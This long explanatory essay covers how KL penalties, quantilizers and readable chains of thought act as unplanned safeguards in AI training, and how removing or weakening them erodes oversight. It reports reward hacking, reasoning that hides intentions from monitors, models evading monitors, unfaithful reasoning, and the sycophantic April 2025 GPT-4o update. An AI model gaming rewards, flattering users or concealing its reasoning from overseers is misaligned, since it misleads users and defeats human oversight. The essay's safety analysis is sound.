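where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p‖p*). Only the second part depends on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = p*.

Suppose a user asks a medical question and the model has three possible answers. The reward model scores the two correct answers accurately but scores the third very inaccurately. The figures in this example are invented.

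| Answer | True value | Reward r | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 70% | 45.7% | 0.4% |
| Thorough and correct | 2 | 2 | 29.9% | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| Impressive, but cites an invented study | −5 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 90.5% |
| *Average reward* | | | 1.30 | 1.57 | 3.81 |
| *Average true value* | | | 1.29 | 1.45 | −4.34 |

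At β = 1, training improves both averages. At β = 0.25, the reward more than doubles again, but the model cites an invented study nine times out of ten. Researchers call this over-optimization, meaning that the proxy keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a language model's true performance started to decline once its KL divergence grew too large.

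In the example, true value peaks at a β just below 1, but developers couldn't find that peak because they don't have the true-value column. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. Developers can get some warning by having people grade samples during training, though graders will mostly catch the problems they are looking for.

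### What the penalty was for and what else it preserves

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty in 2019, in early work on training language models from human preferences, and adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) credits Stiennon and colleagues (2020) with proposing the penalty as a remedy for reward hacking, and cites their finding that a model optimized on a learned reward eventually produces nonsense. The penalty is an explicit safeguard against reward hacking because it keeps the language model's responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model is most reliable.

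The penalty also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses with the same reward, because the formula for p* multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Suppose a model starts out writing nine correct proofs that people can follow for every correct proof in a private shorthand, and an automatic checker gives both kinds full marks. With the penalty, the optimum keeps that nine-to-one ratio. Without it, a model that writes only correct shorthand proofs still gets full marks, so training can drift toward shorthand without lowering the score.

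More generally, any property unrelated to the reward is exactly as common in p* as in p₀. The property could be politeness, plain English or a habit of admitting doubt, and nobody needs to have named it. A property that lowers the reward becomes rarer, especially when β is small. With pass-or-fail rewards, many distributions earn the maximum, so *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the penalty mainly as a way of choosing which distribution training moves toward.

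### A guarantee against unlisted costs

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the clearest form of this argument in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would ordinarily take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, with their relative probabilities unchanged. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it behaves more like an ordinary maximizer.

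The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Write p₀(a) for the base probability of action a and P(a) for the quantilizer's. Actions in the best fraction have P(a) = p₀(a)/q, and all others have P(a) = 0. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So P(a) is never more than p₀(a)/q. Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ p₀(a) c(a) ÷ q,

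which is the expected cost of the base distribution divided by q.

Suppose an action costs 1 if it causes a serious accident and 0 otherwise, and one ordinary action in 1,000 causes an accident, so the base cost is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1, or one accident in ten actions. It reaches that limit if every dangerous action ranks in the top 1%. With q = 0.1, the limit is one in 100. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always picks the highest-ranked action, and if that action causes an accident, the maximizer causes one every time.

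The derivation assumes only that the cost isn't negative. The guarantee therefore covers every unlisted harm, and designers don't have to know what they are protecting. An implicit safety constraint also protects against unlisted harms, but by luck and usually without a numerical bound.

Choosing the best of n random samples has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it appears in the sample, and the chance of that is at most n × p₀(a). Expected harm, on any scale without negative values, therefore grows by at most a factor of n. In the earlier example of a feed that shows the most engaging post in its pool, a pool of 100 random posts limits expected harm to 100 times the average. For a pool of a million, the limit is a million times the average, which is too high to offer much protection.

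Above all, the quantilizer needs a safe base distribution. If ordinary actions caused an accident one time in 50, the bound at q = 0.01 would be 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Repeated choices also weaken the protection. Ten separate choices at q = 0.01 can make a particular combination of actions 100¹⁰ times as likely, so the bound does little to prevent a harm that comes only from the combination. An agent could rank whole plans instead of single steps, but that is much harder. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because they may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits that offset them. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

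### Why a KL penalty promises less

A quantilizer caps how much more likely each action can become. A KL penalty depends on the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, so it can still allow a rare action to become vastly more likely.

Suppose the reference model gives a very harmful response once in a billion times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give it at most once in ten million times. Now suppose another model gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. That is ten million times as often as the reference, yet the model's KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.15, almost the same as for the well-behaved β = 1 model in the table.

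The penalty still limits how much average harm can rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a standard inequality to bound how much a proxy's error can grow for a given divergence. For a harm measured from 0 to 1, the inequality implies that the average can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.27 here. A small divergence can therefore stop a harm from becoming the norm, but it can't guarantee that a one-in-a-billion event stays nearly that rare.

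Whether training finds such a response depends on how large the reward's errors can get. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, some models can get arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than it.

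The proof gives a total probability of c/t to rewards above some high level t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence from the reference is roughly (c/t) × log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is how often the reference exceeds t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The model therefore behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces something with an extremely high score.

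When errors are both light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty instead lets true utility grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score far too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, it suggests that the catastrophic case is uncommon in current reward models. Over-optimization still happens, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors are not independent of quality, in which case neither result would apply to real training. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

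### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring distance with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. It averages the ratio p(y)/p₀(y) itself and subtracts 1. In the one-in-a-billion example, the χ² divergence is about 100,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15.

They also prove a guarantee for it. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the behavior of the base policy, the system's starting behavior. Measure both gains in standard deviations of that behavior. Then

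true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) ÷ ρ.

If ρ is 0.8, the divergence is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9, then the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If the proxy has risen by less than 0.6, the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

Their other change, for systems that take many steps, is to compare how often two policies end up in each situation rather than which actions they choose there. One of their tests simulates a patient with diabetes, using a proxy that gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

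The table shows the true reward in four of the tests. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Test | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

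Training without a penalty made every system worse than it had been before training, which is good experimental evidence that the penalty limits harm when the reward is a flawed proxy. In the glucose test, KL scored −73.4 when it compared only actions and −48.9 when it compared situations as well. The second score is close to the −47.6 for χ², so nearly all of the gain over KL on actions came from comparing situations too. The evidence for χ² itself is weaker. On actions alone it scored slightly worse than KL for glucose (−74.8), and its lead of 0.13 for the language model is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. The researchers also reported each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer wouldn't be able to see. In the language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

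### Dropping the penalty to train reasoning

Models now learn to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, by training on problems that a program can check. The program's check replaces the reward model, so the error that the penalty was meant to contain seems to be gone.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that removes the penalty. They explain why in one short paragraph. RLHF, they write, aims to align a model without letting it stray far from the initial one. A model that learns long reasoning moves far from its start anyway, so they consider the restriction unnecessary. They also replace the reward model, which they regard as vulnerable to reward hacking, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

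Yu and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The standard method, GRPO, reached 30%. Five further changes raised the score to 50%, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base. The paper lists a gain for each of the five, but removing the KL penalty is not among them, so the results don't show whether the removal helped. Yu and colleagues also tracked the length of responses, the reward during training and the variety of the model's outputs, but they reported no safety test.

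*DAPO* still limits each update by not rewarding changes in a word's probability beyond a set ratio. But the limit compares the model with its previous version, not with the starting model. A word with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.28% in one round, and 18 such rounds in a row would take it to 85%.

The catastrophic case of Kwa and colleagues can't arise with a pass-or-fail reward, because the reward has a maximum. The penalty would also have provided a guarantee like the quantilizer's. If s is the share of the reference model's answers that pass, and r is the reward for passing, those answers alone contribute s × exp(r/β) to the total Z. No answer can therefore be more than 1/s times as likely in p* as in p₀. On a problem that the reference model solves half the time, any non-negative measure of harm can at most double on average.

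The protection is much weaker on hard problems. Suppose the reference model finds an honest solution once in 10,000 attempts and fools the checker once in 1,000. Then ten out of every eleven of its passing answers are tricks, and with a small β, the optimal model cheats about 91% of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a mathematical study of training with faulty checkers, similarly concludes that a KL limit keeps hacking rare only if the limit is tight and the reference model rarely hacks to begin with. Both results describe ideal training, and a real run may stop well short of the optimum or move away from it.

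The case for keeping the penalty is weaker in this system because Yu and colleagues started with a pretrained model that had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. The penalty would mostly have preserved the patterns that model learned from its training text, which are hardly the safe baseline that Taylor's argument needs.

Other teams have adopted DAPO's recipe. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, also removes the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm.

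### Recipes that kept or restored it

Some teams found that they still needed the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about space and layout easily collapsed without it, and that a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A divergence of 10 then lowers the reward by only 0.001, so it is surprising that the penalty had any effect. The paper suggests that the kind of problem may be the cause.

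ProRL (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it does this because training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, once the accumulated divergence dominates the objective.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applies the same technique to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, again with β at 0.0001. The team argues that removing the penalty makes sense for models fresh from pretraining, but that its own starting model could already reason coherently and was worth staying near. It found that the penalty kept the model's outputs varied and its training stable. The team reset the reference when progress stalled or test scores fell. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains came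 from the whole recipe, which also included several techniques from DAPO.

Resetting the reference after each stage weakens the link to the original model. If each stage reaches its optimum, the factors exp(r/β) multiply, so m stages at the same β give the same result as a single stage at β/m. In the three-answer example, four stages at β = 1 would raise the share of answers citing an invented study from 0.1% to 1.3%, then 12%, 55% and 91%. No single stage looks like a sharp change from the one before, much as in Rasmussen's account of organizations drifting toward an accident.

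In practice, resets can still be the better choice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared them in RLHF with a fixed penalty and with one that weakened on a schedule designed to have the same optimum at each stage, and resets did best. According to the paper, this is because resets keep the model near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, while a weakening penalty does not.

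Strengthening the penalty also has a drawback. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of values of β on a small model. Higher values kept the model closer to the reference but made it explore less. A method that instead suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached the highest true reward, as scored by a separate reward model, at a moderate distance from the reference.

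KL divergence is a crude measure of danger because it ignores the direction in which the model moves. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers. All three are worthless, but a faulty scorer rewards only the second. Moving most of the probability to the first answer produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and reduces exploitation of the scorer. Raising the second answer's probability from 33% to 40% produces a divergence of 0.013 and increases exploitation. A KL penalty would be far larger for the harmless move.

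### Whether dropping it made any model less safe

None of these papers shows that removing the penalty caused a safety loss in a reasoning model. The best evidence of harm, from Laidlaw and colleagues, involves flawed proxy rewards, and a program that checks mathematical answers has far fewer flaws to exploit. The collapse in visual-spatial training was real damage, but developers notice that kind of damage because the scores they watch get worse.

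The penalty therefore meets two of the three tests for an implicit constraint, at least for properties unrelated to reward errors. Developers introduced it for another reason, and the published recipes that removed it include no measurements of what else it might have been preserving. The third test is that harm rises when the penalty is removed, which is plausible from the mathematics but unproven.

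A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could take a model that already has safety training, train two copies on the same mathematics problems, one with the penalty and one without, and compare them once they reach equal accuracy. They could check how often each copy refuses dangerous requests, expresses uncertainty and writes reasoning that people can follow. Accuracy needs to match because the copy without the penalty may learn faster, and comparing the copies after equal training time would mix the effect of removing the penalty with the effect of learning more.

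## Reasoning that people can read

People can usually follow the chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer. Developers now rely on it to check what their models are doing, although nobody designed it for that purpose. It is readable because of how models learn and compute, and developers are changing both.

### Why models reason in words

Language models first learn by predicting human text, including textbook solutions and other writing that explains each step in order. A model that imitates such writing produces steps that people can follow. Wei, Wang and colleagues measured how much these steps help in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Adding written steps to the eight example problems shown before each question raised a large Google model's score on school word problems from 18% to 57%.

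Writing out steps helps partly because of how a transformer, the most common design, computes. It produces each token (a word or piece of a word) by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. If a model with 100 layers has to answer at once, its calculation can have only about 100 steps in a row. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, each one is fed back in at the bottom of the stack, so the calculation can have up to 100,000 steps in a row. Results from the top layer can return to the bottom only as written tokens, so the model has to write some steps down when a problem needs a long series of them.

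Developers built on this to raise scores. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls experiments in mid-2023 that unlocked the ability of pretrained models "to form their own chains of thought". Readability was a by-product, and one paper on this kind of training is titled *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026).

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning provided such evidence after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways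 investigators could piece together what had happened.

### The argument that it is useful and fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and Mikulik, 2025), a position paper with co-authors from several rival AI companies, gives two reasons to expect that written reasoning will reveal bad intentions. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need written steps, some of it has to appear in the text. Models also often write down their intentions when they don't need to. The second reason depends only on habit, so the protection should be strongest against plans too complicated to carry out without writing. Korbak and colleagues accept that some misbehavior will go unnoticed.

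They also argue that this protection may be fragile, because it depends on features of training and design that developers might change for unrelated reasons. They ask developers to consider how each of these decisions affects monitorability. Like the follow graph, readable reasoning existed for reasons other than safety. Unusually, researchers pointed out its value as a safeguard while it was still largely in place.

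### What erodes it and what developers gain

Rewarding only the final answer lets a model find whatever reasoning works best, without anyone having to grade the steps. But nothing in the reward favors clear English, and some teams have also dropped the KL penalty, which would have limited drift into shorthand. Bronson Schoen, who reads unpublished chains of thought for the safety organization Apollo Research, has seen such drift. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that he found words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" becoming far more common as training went on. He estimated that they had roughly their English meaning a third of the time, and he couldn't be sure what they meant the rest of the time. These are one reader's impressions, though few outsiders have read as much of this material.

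A developer can also reward reasoning for how it looks, which produces tidy text that a company can show to customers, without rude or alarming remarks. But a model can then learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while still misbehaving, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

OpenAI has committed to not applying this pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, but it later found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models. Even with a written rule, someone still needs to check that the training code follows it. OpenAI investigated the incident and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed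 about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Better pretraining is harder to object to, because it improves almost everything a model does. Developers track it with perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this correlation and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. To avoid this effect entirely, a developer would have to stop improving its base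 models.

Changes in architecture can remove the need for words more directly. In a design called recurrent depth, the model runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If the 100-layer stack in the earlier example ran eight times, the model could take 800 steps in a row before writing a token. The results pass between runs as vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't read. Kahn reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that the method reduces the computing power each prompt needs. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

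### DeepSeek's language reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek saw readability decline during training and measured how restoring it affected performance. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models built on the same pretrained base. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers, but not on the content of the reasoning. The January 2025 version of the paper reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning also became hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese, which were both common in the base model's training text.

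For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning again. This time, the reward was the accuracy reward plus the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reasoning in mixed languages solves 72% of problems and has 60% of its words in the target language, while reasoning only in the target language solves 70%. If only accuracy counts, mixing languages scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70. If the language reward adds the share of words in the target language, reasoning in one language scores higher, at 1.70 to 1.32, and the developer gives up two percentage points of accuracy. Adding just over 5% of that share would have been enough to make reasoning in one language score higher.

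The language reward turned a by-product into a stated requirement, and DeepSeek reported that it slightly reduced performance in its own test. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, gives details for a smaller model. Its reasoning became steadily less consistent in language during training without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

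DeepSeek said it added the reward because people prefer readable reasoning. The paper doesn't present the reward as a way to catch misbehavior, so it records the feature but not the harm that the feature might prevent. The reward also measures only part of readability. A sentence that repeatedly used the word "illusions" without explanation would get full marks, since every word is English. The reported loss in performance comes only from reducing language mixing in models that still need to write their steps, so it can't tell us how much performance would be lost by keeping a more capable model writing.

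### The findings of late 2026

Researchers track two abilities as rough proxies for monitorability. The first is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out steps, with difficulty measured by how long the problem takes a person. The second, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model that can't control its reasoning for a harmless request probably can't disguise it for a worse purpose.

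Results on the second measure, controllability, looked reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on over 13,000 tasks. Depending on the model, instructions to control the chain of thought were followed in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instructions, then kept failing. Controllability was somewhat higher in larger models but fell with longer reasoning, and in one small open model it dropped by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it did not understand why the scores were so low or know whether they would stay low.

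They did not stay low. The table compares Astra with earlier models.

| Measure | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written steps, in minutes for a strong competition student | At most about 6 | About 40 |
| Tasks from many fields solved half the time without written steps, in minutes for a person | About 3 (GPT-5.5) | Probably 15–40 |
| Reasoning controlled as instructed, for chains of 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% |

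The mathematics figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). When the institute first tested Astra, it estimated about 30 minutes and warned that test questions might have leaked into the training data and inflated the result.

The figure for GPT-5.5 in the second row is from Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also found that this time horizon had doubled about every year since 2019. At that rate, going from 3 minutes to 30 would take more than three years. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports that the team's median forecast had been 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the set, so the team had to assume how it would do on longer ones. The team's estimates for Astra range from 8 minutes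 to an hour.

The controllability figures are from OpenAI's own report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. According to The Stack, the same report describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

OpenAI attributes Astra's result to a jump in general ability rather than to the new architecture or any direct pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this probably doesn't explain all of it, because the drop is much larger than the earlier trend would predict and because OpenAI's March study had found that reinforcement learning lowers controllability. Wang and colleagues have since found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both raise controllability. The March study used one small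 model trained on mathematics, which may be why its result didn't generalize. Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, so architecture can contribute in principle, but it is unclear how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's result.

These results bear out a prediction from May 2026, when UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might degrade. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. This finding was based on tests of models before release, which UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes for a general audience. The institute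 also found that recent models evade some monitors more often than earlier ones did. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Whether written reasoning was ever a faithful record

A skeptic could reply that little is being lost, because a chain of thought was never a true account of how a model reached its answer. Good experimental evidence supports that premise. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned toward A on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task.

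Models trained to reason do this too. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

A record with so many gaps can still reveal that a model is unsafe, though it can't establish safety. Suppose a model has a bad habit, and its written reasoning mentions the habit in a quarter of the cases where it affects the output. If the omissions are independent, the chance of finding no mention in 20 such cases is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Developers who read many transcripts would therefore almost certainly discover the habit, though they would miss most individual instances. The calculation fails if the reasoning always omits the same thing, as it did with option A in Turpin's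 models.

Overseers also don't need a full account of what caused an answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures whether a monitor can identify particular properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it will do harm. By this more modest standard, written reasoning has done well. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating on a set of coding tasks, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

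The difference in task difficulty can reconcile the two bodies of evidence. A hint gives the answer away, so the model doesn't need to write down how it used the hint. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that only justifies an answer from reasoning the model needs to compute one. If the model left too much out of the second kind, it would fail at the task. The first row of the table matters so much because, when the limit rises from 6 minutes to 40, the text can be mere justification for many more tasks.

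A model that needs to write in order to reason can still hide its purpose. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the model to a plotter whose notebook the secret police will read. The plotter can still use it to work out train schedules, as long as the notes leave out the reason for the trip. The skeptic is right that people were never reading a complete record, but wrong to conclude that losing it would matter little, because even the partial record revealed a good deal that nothing else did.

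### Readability as a requirement

Readable reasoning no longer meets the third test for an implicit constraint, which is that no requirement mentions the harm. OpenAI began reporting both controllability and monitorability with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for such reports into a filing to the AI Office. Writing the safeguard down made its decline visible within months, which never happened with the follow graph. It did not stop the decline, and OpenAI released Astra anyway. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the 2025 paper, said that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

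Further training might restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for reducing a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including one trained to compress its reasoning. It also helped with models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded.

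This goes further than DeepSeek's language reward, which counted words regardless of what they revealed. But the three models had lost monitorability through deliberate changes to their training, whereas Astra seems to have lost it largely because it is more capable. A reward can encourage a model like Astra to write informative reasoning, but it will still be able to solve many problems without doing so.

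## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also weaken a safeguard by changing the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the update reduced the influence of a part of the training reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

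### What users saw and how OpenAI responded

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI wrote that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

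Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May.

The version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, though less so. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to its late-March version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had both been too sycophantic, but the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The investigation also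 found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. It does not attribute them to the withdrawn update, which was in general use for only about four days.

### How a new weight changes the preferred answer

OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good responses, then trains it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each response. These signals include whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each is a proxy reward, and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

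The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum. In an invented example, someone describes a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank or a flattering answer. The primary signal has a weight of 1 throughout.

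| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total, ratings weighted 0 | Total, ratings weighted 0.3 | Total, ratings weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

The frank answer scores 0.2 higher on the primary signal and the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher on user ratings, so the flattering answer wins once the weight on ratings passes 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. This happens without anyone altering either signal or lowering the weight on the primary one. Unlike in the earlier feasible-set model, the options stay the same and the objective changes.

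The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. OpenAI's engineers usually test changes separately and then combine them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. The example shows how combining them can go wrong. Suppose better memory makes flattery more personal and adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total. Suppose also that the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and that a KL penalty with β = 0.05 keeps it near that starting point.

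| Changes included | Frank answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2% |
| Memory | 0.10 | 12% |
| User ratings, weighted 0.3 | 0.05 | 27% |
| Both | −0.05 | 73% |

With either change alone, frank answers remain more common than flattering ones, but the two together make flattery the usual response. This resembles Rasmussen's ferry, where separate departments each used up some of the same margin. Testing the changes separately would have given a team warning only if it measured the share of flattering answers, which rises in both tests, and not just correctness and user satisfaction.

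OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly, which is weaker evidence than the example assumes.

### What the review could detect

Before release, the update went through four kinds of check. The first was offline evaluations, in which staff run a model on fixed prompts and score its answers. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. They could show that the model had kept its abilities, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

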